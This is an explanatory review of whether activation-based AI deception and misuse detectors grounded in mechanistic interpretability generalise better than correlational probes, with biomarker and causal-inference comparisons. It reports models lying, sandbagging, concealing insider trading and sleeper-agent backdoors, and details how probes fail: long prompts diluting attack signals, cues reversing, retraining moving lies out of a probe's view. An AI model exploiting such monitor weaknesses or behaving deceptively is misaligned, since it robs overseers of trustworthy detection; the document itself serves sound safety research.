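# Do AI safety detectors built on mechanistic understanding generalise better than correlational ones?

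## What is being compared, and what do the terms mean?

In AI safety, a detector (or monitor) is a procedure that scores a language model's input, output or internal activity for an unwanted behaviour, such as lying to a user. Many detectors read only text, but others read the model's internal activity, which is the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Developers already use this second kind. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a public account of a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of internal activity on transcripts from the model's training. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, also in 2026, Anthropic tried several techniques for interpreting internal activity.

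A detector is correlational if its developers chose it only because its score correlates with the label in the available data, for example because it separates honest responses from dishonest ones. It is mechanistic if they chose or checked it using an account of how the model produces the behaviour. The question is which kind works better on data unlike the data used to build it. A correlational detector and a mechanistic one can perform exactly the same calculation, in which case they will make the same mistakes. An account of the mechanism can still change which detector people choose and how much they should trust it on unlabelled cases. Medicine has faced a similar choice for decades with biomarkers, such as blood pressure, that are used in place of something harder to observe.

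### Probes, scores and thresholds

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a list of numbers, its activations, and in a large model the list runs to thousands. A linear probe takes such a list, h, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, and adds up the products and a constant:

score = w·h + b

Suppose h had only three numbers, with weights w = (0.5, −1, 0.25) and b = −1. A response with activations (2, −1, 4) scores 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. A response with activations (2, 2, 4) scores 1 − 2 + 1 − 1 = −1. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags only the first response. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. To fit a probe, researchers choose w and b from labelled examples, often by logistic regression and sometimes by subtracting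 the average activations of honest responses from the average for dishonest ones.

A lie detector of this sort takes very little compute. It averages the activations over the tokens of a response and does one vector multiplication, without running the model again. It also needs a definition of a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as an assertion that the model believes to be false, so an honest mistake doesn't count. It defines the model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when nothing presses it to lie.

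Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two lies score 3 and 1, and two honest answers score 2 and 0, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector usually ranks honest answers above lies.

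AUROC describes a ranking, while a working monitor has to draw a line somewhere. The usual way is to fix a false-alarm rate: run the probe on ordinary answers and put the threshold where it flags, say, 1% of them. The choice matters more than one might expect. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested a probe for false reports by AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its AUROC was 0.979, which sounds nearly finished. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the runs that contained a false report. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% all of them. (There were only 37 such runs, so these are 7, 21 and 37 catches.)

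Detection is even harder when lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, a detector that catches 90 of them with a 1% false-alarm rate will also flag 999 honest answers, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

All such figures apply only to the data on which they were measured. Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ systematically from the data used to fit the detector, and this change in the data is called a distribution shift. One of the datasets that Al Zami and colleagues use shows how a shift can make a detector less accurate. In this dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier testing has shown that it does know. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of this kind, so a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge, without using activations, reaches an AUROC of 0.916. The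 same rule would flag honest replies to users whose questions the model really cannot answer. A probe fitted to that dataset could pick up the same cue and still have a high AUROC on it.

### Changing the activations

Reading activations reveals what accompanies a lie. To find out what contributes to one, researchers alter the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a direction v to them,

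h ← h + λv

where λ sets the strength and the sign. Ablation removes a direction, or sets the output of some component to zero. If altering a part of the activations changes the model's behaviour, that part is a causal feature.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, used both steering and ablation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Under prompts that told the model to lie, steering it towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, and steering it the other way reduced the share to zero. For the ablation, they searched for the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) whose removal reduced lying most. On questions the model normally gets right, zeroing 12 of its 1,024 heads cut false answers to the level of its ordinary mistakes.

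Another difficulty is that single numbers in h rarely mean anything on their own. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address this by learning, without labels, to represent h as a few active features drawn from a large set. An SAE is a second network, trained to reconstruct h from those features. People or another language model can then describe many of the features by looking at the texts that activate them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that accurate reconstruction does not show that these features are the only sparse way to represent the activations.

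### Four grades of mechanistic understanding

Researchers use the word "mechanistic" loosely. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) calls its approach to detecting deception mechanistic, but the approach consists of linear probes trained on the model's activations. The probes reach accuracy above 90% on the larger reasoning models. The team also looked for more directions that encode deception by finding one, deleting it from the activations and searching again. They found between 20 and nearly 100, depending on the model. With that many candidates, a probe's accuracy doesn't show which of them, if any, the model uses to produce a lie.

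The interpretability researcher Sam Marks defines interpretability more narrowly, as "techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation". This excludes a probe used only as a black-box classifier. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of probes in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so they treat its findings as correlations and would use them only to generate hypotheses for causal tests. They allow that a correlation might be acceptable where it carries over to the new data, though it is hard to know whether it will.

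The term "mechanistic understanding" is used for at least four different things, not counting the bare probe. An example helps distinguish them. A chat model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia but answers "Sydney" under some prompt, and someone proposes to detect this by reading a feature F.

Grade one is a description of what F responds to. An analyst reads the texts on which F is most active, finds con artists and forged letters, and labels F "deception". The usual check is whether the label predicts F's activity on fresh text. This doesn't show whether F is active when the model itself outputs "Sydney", since a feature could respond only to stories about liars. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) records obvious cases of strategic lying that did not activate the SAE features related to deception. Joshi and colleagues add that automatically written descriptions can score highly even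 on random structure, so a convincing label is weaker evidence than it looks.

Grade two is evidence that changing F changes the behaviour. For example, turning F down makes the model say "Canberra", and turning it up under an honest prompt makes it say "Sydney". *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) applies this test to features from transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A feature counted as a deception feature only if steering it flipped the model between revealing and withholding a secret key, and 112 features passed. The test is non-trivial, but a feature that governs all kinds of refusal could presumably pass it too. Many good detectors fail this kind of test. The direction studied in *Rift* (2026) separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93, yet adding it to a small Qwen model did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it from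 a lying model did not restore the truth in any of eight cases.

People also tend to conclude too much from a successful intervention. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If changing some activations changes the refusal rate, this shows that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for a new style of attack. In the running example, F might be one of several routes to "Sydney", and a detector that reads F would miss lies produced through another route.

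Grade three is a tested algorithm, meaning an account of the steps from input to output with a check on each. Huan and colleagues partly meet this standard. Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens, which carry no content, between the user's question and the model's reply. When the model lies, these tokens take in the subject of the question ("Australia") around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the answer reads out the combined result around layer 13. Blocking these transfers disrupted the lying, on average over 200 examples, and the same interventions showed no such pattern when the prompt asked for the truth.

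A lie detector built on this account would read the formatting tokens in those layers, before the model writes the first word of its answer. Its builder could also predict where it should fail, for instance on a lie that the model arrives at only halfway through a long reply. The account is still incomplete, because it describes where information travels but not what the components compute at each step. Sharkey and colleagues note that a circuit (the set of components that supposedly performs a task) can match the model's behaviour well on average but poorly on any individual input, and a monitor has to judge individual inputs. They add that methods for finding circuits struggle with backup components, which take over when others fail.

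Grade four is a reason why the behaviour cannot occur without the signal. On the definition above, the answer "Sydney" is a lie only if the model believes a different answer, whichever components produce the word. This follows from the meaning of "lie" and does not require identifying a circuit, so grade four does not necessarily build on the other three.

Al Zami and colleagues turned this reasoning into a detector for false denials of knowledge. They took 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, wrote the same denials into the model's reply after every question, and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. The resulting "knowledge direction" separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on a fourth. The reasoning is sound, because a false denial requires knowledge, but nothing guarantees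 that one fixed direction, found with 120 questions, captures that knowledge in every model. The two groups of questions also differ enough in topic and form for a text classifier to tell them apart 95% of the time. A model that answers truthfully has the knowledge too, so the detector also has to take account of what the reply asserts.

### Biomarkers and the two uses of a marker

The standard American definitions of "biomarker" and "surrogate endpoint" come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the national medical research agency. A biomarker is a defined characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biological processes, disease processes, or responses to an exposure or treatment. It does not measure how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement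 that a clinical trial uses in place of such an outcome, which is called the true endpoint.

Haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects a person's average blood sugar over the past few months, has two different uses. Doctors use it to diagnose type 2 diabetes. Its accuracy for diagnosis is measured by sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative (one minus the false-alarm rate). Regulators use it to assess drugs, accepting a reduction in A1c during a trial as evidence that the drug will prevent diabetic damage to small blood vessels. Blood pressure is likewise used both to diagnose hypertension and to approve drugs for it.

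A marker used to recognise a condition in new cases must occur with that condition, while a marker used to judge whether an intervention worked must *change* with the outcome. A treatment may shift the marker without affecting the disease, or may harm the patient in some other way. According to the Working Group, a correlation across individuals is therefore necessary for a surrogate endpoint but not sufficient, and validation for one purpose does not automatically serve another. The Prentice criteria of 1989, a set of conditions for trusting a surrogate, concern only the judging of interventions. Occasionally the biomarker is the disease itself, so the two requirements nearly coincide, which is medicine's nearest equivalent to grade four. In hepatitis C, for example, clinicians regard a sustained absence of the virus after treatment as a virologic cure.

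An AI monitor can also be used both for recognition and as a surrogate endpoint. A company that runs a lie probe over each new response is using it for recognition. If the company then retrains its model to be more honest and cites lower probe scores as proof that the retraining worked, it is using the probe as a surrogate endpoint. The scores might have fallen because the model lies less, or because it now represents its lies in a part of activation space that the probe does not read. An AUROC measured before the retraining cannot be used to determine which happened.

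## How well do detectors trained on correlations hold up on new data?

Some correlations still hold on data that look very different from the training set. A mechanistic detector has to outperform the correlational detectors that work on such data, as well as the better-known ones that fail.

### Probes that carried over

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, where the text suggests that the exchange could lead to serious harm. They used GPT-4o to generate all of the roughly 8,000 training texts in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes but otherwise as alike as possible. The texts varied in length, tone and language (English, French, German or Hindi). The team also trained a classifier on word counts alone and removed texts containing the words it relied on most.

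They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including doctors' notes, social media posts about mental health, and records of a model using software tools. Their main probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B. A classifier based on word statistics and trained on the same texts did far worse on the outside data, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

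The labelling made the test easier than deployment would be, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the team discarded cases it rated ambiguous. Even so, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the team's best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model they prompted or trained to do the same task. On the mental health posts, the probes did worse than almost every alternative, and the team does not know why. Single words could also mislead the main probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed.

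Wiryadi (2026) gave probes of this kind what looks like a much harder test by translating the evaluation data into Indonesian, a language absent from the training texts. The probes were not retrained, and their mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. Moving from synthetic training texts to natural texts had caused a much larger drop, between 6% and 13%.

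Results looked even better in an older study from 2024, in which Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. To build a detector, the researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.993 for detecting prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour, although neither text mentions code or dates.

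The control experiments make this less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and pairs built from ordinary questions with one plainly false answer reached up to 0.987. The signal was large enough for a random direction to find. In some of the middle layers, activations for coding questions differed from each other mainly in whether the trigger was present. Anthropic suggested that the training that planted the trigger may have created this signal, in which case a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. Later work on models trained to lie supports this concern. Cooney and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Al Zami and colleagues, found that such models often do not hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. On new models that verifiably did hold it, detectors that used activations became much less accurate, while a language model that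 read the written reasoning stayed accurate.

### Lies unlike the training lies

The standard method for building a deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers write a simple factual statement into the model's reply, once under an instruction to pretend to be honest and once under an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They leave out the last few tokens, so the probe's input is, for example, "The blue whale is the..." without the word that makes the sentence true or false. Since the reply's words are the same in both cases, the probe can only tell them apart by some effect of the instruction.

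A probe trained on these bare facts scored above 0.96 on much more detailed cases, including a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately underperforms on a test. But it also fired on completely honest replies, and later studies found that it flagged fiction and role-play. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a model playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers guess that the probe reacts to replies that don't fit the role, and in this role the expected reply was a lie.

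A probe built with the same method on Gemma 2 9B had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets, but the range matters more than the mean. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood, and 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to misstate facts it knows.

To test whether a better instruction could fix this, the team wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, along with dozens of other phrasings. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. The best all-round probe raised the mean AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best deception-type probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108.

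That larger gain is an upper bound, because the team chose each winning probe by its score on the test data, and the highest of 16 noisy scores is partly luck. When they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset and tested on the other, the same probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated datasets for each type of deception, and the probe made for that type beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases. A developer who knows which kind of lie to expect can therefore gain something by matching the probe to it, but a monitor is often meant to catch lies that nobody expected.

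Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore separate lies from honest replies within those datasets, though some of that separation may come from quirks of the data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers some evidence for a more general signal. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe restricted to a few of the main directions of variation in its training activations did nearly as well on three unseen deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. This suggests that ordinary fitting can miss a direction that transfers even when it is available in the training data.

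The largest test of this kind is Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), which contains seven datasets with a total of 72,863 lies and honest responses written by four open models. The benchmark's own probe, built by the standard recipe on layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, had an AUROC of 0.12 on the dataset of false denials of hazardous knowledge described earlier. Reversing the probe's sign would have given 0.88, but a developer would need labelled lies to know to reverse it.

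Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way at the model's middle layer, and its AUROC on the same lies was 0.936. Yet at the benchmark's threshold, set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the probe caught none of the 139 lies. AUROC can be high even then because it measures only how well the probe ranks lies above honest answers from the same dataset. If honest answers about hazardous topics scored between 0 and 1 and lies about them scored between 2 and 3, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 5 would miss every lie.

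Probes trained on a single dataset of lies averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others, and did worse than guessing in 6 of the 30 pairings of training and test datasets. Training on all the other datasets together raised the average on the one left out to 0.850, or 0.915 excluding the false denials, so variety in the training lies helps considerably. A language model judging the transcripts was the best detector on the benchmark overall, but it could not detect the false denials because the text alone does not show what the tested model knows.

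The standard recipe trains probes on replies the model did not write, and Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that this makes them less accurate. Among their probes for eight behaviours, those for deception lost the most performance when the subject area changed.

### Why ordinary test splits flatter a detector

Researchers usually pool their examples, shuffle them, and set some aside for testing. The test examples are new to the probe, but they come from the same sources as the training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines how this affects tests of probes for malicious prompts. Such prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or document that an AI agent reads). Fomin assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Many contain only benign or only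 malicious prompts. For example, the emails from the Enron company are all benign. A probe that has only learned to recognise Enron emails will label them all correctly, and each will count as a success on a shuffled test set.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The researcher trains a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with shuffled data and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The drop also varied widely between datasets, with accuracy falling from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. For one set of injection attacks on tool-using agents, the probe caught 98.9% using Llama's activations and none using those of a small Qwen model.

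Some of the drop is probably due to differing thresholds. The 0.912 figure pools scores from many separately fitted probes, and Fomin notes that their best thresholds vary widely. But a classifier could also identify which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time using the same activations, which is direct evidence that shortcuts were available.

One remedy, deleting 16 of the directions that identify the dataset, slightly lowered average accuracy. It raised accuracy on one unseen set of attacks by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34. The directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks. Six other standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

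A detector can also learn a shortcut from a single dataset. In *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a probe separated clean screens from screens overlaid with a banner containing a malicious message. The AUROC was just as high when the banner contained meaningless scrambled text. Holding out whole datasets for testing would not reveal this shortcut if all of them displayed their attacks in the same way.

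In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortcuts themselves. They trained probes on one set of harmful requests and one set of benign ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same two sets, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two unseen sets. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, such as replacing a bomb recipe with a bread recipe. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests in a different style, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

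When asked directly whether a request was harmful, the same models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, so the information the probes needed was available. The probes had instead learned an easier way to separate the two training sets, and counting words separated those sets nearly as well. This was an extreme case, because each source supplied at most 500 prompts and nothing prevented differences in style from correlating with the label. The catch rates also depend on a fixed threshold, so they don't show how well the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

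Despite these failures, probes can still outperform other detectors on some kinds of attack. Fomin compared his probe, always tested on datasets that were not used to train it, with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta that reads only text. At similar false-alarm rates, the probe caught 53% of instructions hidden in outside material, and LlamaGuard caught 27%. On plainly harmful requests, which LlamaGuard is built to catch, LlamaGuard caught 97% and the probe caught 65%.

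### A shift in length

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts because training on very long ones takes a lot of compute. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attack requests, but 99.1% when the team placed attack requests before, after or among large amounts of computer code.

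Averaging explains this, because the other tokens in a long prompt outweigh the harmful request. Suppose each of the request's 50 tokens scores +10 and every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens. In a prompt of 500,000 tokens it is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

The team addressed this by computing a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and taking the highest. Their chosen probe of this type, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3.0% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long ordinary prompts. Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, which have more chances to produce a high score by accident. A simpler linear probe that took the maximum of a running average missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless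 multi-turn conversations about security.

Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini. The repair required understanding how the probe turns activations into a score, but not how Gemini represents an attack. Even after the repair, the chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that build up over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 14% and 21% respectively, but it costs far more to run.

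### What makes a shift mild?

How different new data look to a reader poorly predicts how well a detector will work on them. Translation into Indonesian replaced nearly every word but lowered AUROC by about 0.01, while switching from one set of harmful English requests to another made probes miss most of the new requests.

Performance on new data seems to depend on whether the features that correlated with the label in training still do. Translation alters high-stakes and low-stakes conversations in the same way and preserves their content. The training texts also came in four languages, with both classes in each, so language did not help predict the label. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the harmful training requests differed from the benign ones in source and phrasing as well as in harmfulness. The probe could use any of these differences, but the new requests had only harmfulness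 in common with the harmful training requests. The worst case is a cue that accompanied dishonest answers in training but accompanies honest ones in the new data. The AUROC then falls below 0.5, as it did for the false denials at layer 20.

A monitor can also fail on new data when the cue it relies on is still present. A long prompt can dilute the cue, or the shift in data can move all the scores below the threshold. These faults are easier to repair. A developer can test for dilution by inserting known attacks into long documents, and can reset the threshold using only honest traffic from the new setting, without examples of lies.

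Developers will find it harder to discover that a cue has stopped working if they have no labelled examples of the behaviour in the new setting. Even a few examples can help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probes with 32 labelled conversations from the settings where the probes would be used. Developers can collect 32 medical conversations in an afternoon, but they may not have 32 confirmed cases of a model lying on its own initiative.

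## Why would knowing the mechanism help a detector on new data?

The main theoretical argument for mechanistic detectors is that causal knowledge can help a developer choose which cues to trust in a new setting when they have no labelled examples of lies from it. A correlation in a dataset depends on everything that shaped the dataset, and much of that changes from place to place. This is one reason prediction models fitted in one hospital can do worse in another. The link from a cause to its effect depends on fewer things, so it is more likely to hold in a new setting.

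*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) retells a medical example. Researchers in the 1990s used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. In such records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model fitted to the records would predict a lower risk of death for asthmatic patients, so doctors relying on it might send them home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

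Formally, the argument is that P(Y | direct causes), the probability of a target Y given the values of all its direct causes, stays the same when the setting changes, provided that the change does not alter the mechanism that produces Y. This relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) states that under this principle, a change in one mechanism gives no information about the others and does not influence them.

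Suppose a model lies when some internal feature F is active. Translating the prompts may change how often F is active, but F should still have the same effect on the answer. Suppose also that the lies in the training data were long because they were responses to essay prompts. Lies in the next dataset need not be longer than honest answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor uses two yes/no signals and half of all responses are lies. Signal C detects a cause of lying and correctly classifies 85% of lies and 85% of honest responses in every setting. Signal S detects a correlate of lying and is right 95% of the time in training. The two signals make errors independently of each other, both among lies and among honest responses.

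When S indicates a lie and C doesn't, the best rule on the training data follows S. This combination occurs with probability 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425 among lies and 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425 among honest responses, so the response is a lie 77% of the time. By the same calculation, the best rule also follows S when C indicates a lie and S doesn't. Since the rule gives the shared answer when the signals agree, it always gives the same answer as S and has the same accuracy as S in a new setting.

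| Accuracy of S in the new setting | Accuracy of the trained rule | AUROC of the trained score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.983 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.963 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.939 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.847 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.675 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.163 |

C alone has an accuracy of 85% and an AUROC of 0.85 in every row. The accuracy of the correlate, S, can therefore fall by ten points before relying on the cause alone would be more accurate. It can fall by about 25 points before the cause alone would have a higher AUROC, because C still helps to rank responses on which S gives the same answer. Relying on the cause is therefore better only when the correlate weakens a lot or reverses.

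The example depends on its assumptions, including balanced classes. If only 1% of responses are lies, the best trained rule flags a response only when both signals indicate a lie, so C does matter. The example also has only one correlate. A detector that uses many correlates would lose less if they failed at different times.

The biggest assumption is that C stays 85% accurate on lies and on honest responses. This doesn't follow from causal theory, even if the mechanism never changes. A stable mechanism fixes how often a response is a lie when C is active and when it isn't, but a monitor's catch rate is how often C is active when a response is a lie. Suppose that in every setting, 85% of responses with C active are lies, as are 15% of the rest. If C is active in half of responses, the monitor catches 85% of lies. In a setting where C is active in only 100 of 1,000 responses, those 100 include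 85 lies and the other 900 include 135. The monitor then catches 85 of the 220 lies, or 39%, although its overall accuracy is still 85% and the causal link hasn't changed.

### Effects can be stable too

A signal that is an *effect* of the behaviour can be more reliable on new data. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes which probabilities stay the same when the data changes. If an outside factor changes only how often the behaviour Y occurs, and Y causes the signal X, then P(X | Y) stays the same. This matters for a monitor because P(X | Y) determines both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. If the outside factor acts on X, and X causes Y, then P(Y | X) stays the same. If it acts on both, which Reddy and colleagues think is usual, neither probability has to stay the same.

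Doctors who diagnose an illness from its symptoms are relying on its effects. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who predicted illness only from its causes would throw away important information. But effects become less reliable when something interferes between the condition and the symptom. A patient who has taken paracetamol, for example, may have influenza without a fever. Similarly, a trace that lying leaves in a model's later activations could be an excellent signal until further training removed the trace but not the lying.

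### A test on sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features generalise better to new domains. They used 16 tasks with tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a person or a hospital stay, and each column is a feature. The tasks included predicting income, diabetes, voting and death in hospital. Each dataset divided naturally into domains, and they tested the classifiers on a domain left out of training. This was New England for the income task and people without a high school diploma for the unemployment task.

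They sorted the features using published research and, for the intensive-care data, advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected the feature. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features passed: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features also included body mass index and exercise, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Six features, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

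Classifiers that used every feature had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, within statistical error, both in the training domains and in the new one. Classifiers that used only causal features generally didn't lose less accuracy in the new domain either. The drop was significantly smaller with all features on 7 tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop on only one task, hospital mortality, where the classifier predicted the majority outcome for everyone.

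The comparison with the strict causal set is not very fair, because that set had only 5 of the 7,491 features for the two intensive-care tasks, and on 7 of the 16 tasks the classifiers that used it did little more than predict the majority outcome. The wider set is a fairer comparison. Its drop was indistinguishable from the full set's on 15 tasks, but its accuracy in the new domain was never higher than the full set's by more than the margin of error.

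Two further results are harder to dismiss. Five tasks included features that were probably effects of the target. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks. The team also tried 500 random subsets of features on each of 14 tasks, and only one task had any subset that clearly beat the full set. That task was to predict whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, and the winning subsets all left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. But the mix of skills differed greatly between schools, so the classifiers had probably learned little about the skills tested in the new schools.

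### Why the theory did not predict this

The theorem behind the causal approach says that the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error of all predictors over a family of new settings in which the features may change by any amount. In the two-signal example, C guarantees 85% accuracy while S has no guarantee, but choosing C for that reason gives up ten points of accuracy wherever S remains reliable. Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations in which they controlled the shift. The causal features performed best only when the shift was strong and confined to effects of the target.

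The theorem also requires the data to contain every direct cause of the target, and the mechanism to be the same in the new setting. Surveys and hospital records rarely satisfy the first condition. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions are realistic for such data.

Machlanski and colleagues replied that the features labelled causal often did not behave as causes should. In three of the datasets with the largest gaps between causal and full feature sets, many of these features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. The researchers conclude that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured factors were interfering. When they built an artificial dataset in which the non-causal features reversed their relation to the target,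 the causal predictor did better.

This defends the theory but makes it somewhat less useful. Nastl and Hardt had chosen their causal features conservatively, from published research. If such a feature no longer counts as causal whenever its relation to the target shifts, a developer can't rely on the causal label before seeing data from the new setting, and that is when the label was supposed to help.

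Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden factors that influence both the features and the target. In their example, Y rises with X within every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards because the environments differ in an unrecorded third variable. Extra features can stand in for that variable even if they have no effect on Y. Nastl and Hardt's results fit this account. When they removed non-causal features one at a time, the features whose removal lowered accuracy in the new domain included the state a person lived in and the year of the survey, both of which carry information about the local economy. Using all the features isn't always best, though. In Reddy and colleagues' own comparison, a neural network reached 73.8% out of domain with the arguably causal features, 73.3% with all of them, and 69.7% with only the strictly causal ones.

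Another criticism is that the usual datasets cannot show the benefits of causal features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) derives a condition for a fair test, which is that the non-causal correlations must reverse, or weaken enough, in the new data. This condition generalises the 85% line in the worked example. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) audits leading benchmarks and finds that most appear to lack such shifts. Averages can also hide them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a strong overall link between accuracy on old and new data can be an artefact of pooling different kinds of new examples.

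The cue a lie detector relies on can reverse its meaning on new data, as the probes with AUROCs well below 0.5 showed. Census variables seldom reverse their meaning between American regions. The tabular results are therefore good evidence that labelling a feature "causal" doesn't make it transfer, but weaker evidence about what happens to a deception probe when its cue reverses.

### Fewer features to fit

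Causal knowledge could also help when the setting stays the same, by identifying which features to use. A target's Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting it. Under standard assumptions, this set consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. So even on the causal account, the best set for prediction includes effects.

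A short list of features reduces the noise from fitting. For ordinary linear regression with n examples and p features, where the features include the whole boundary, the expected extra error is

σ²p / (n − p − 1)

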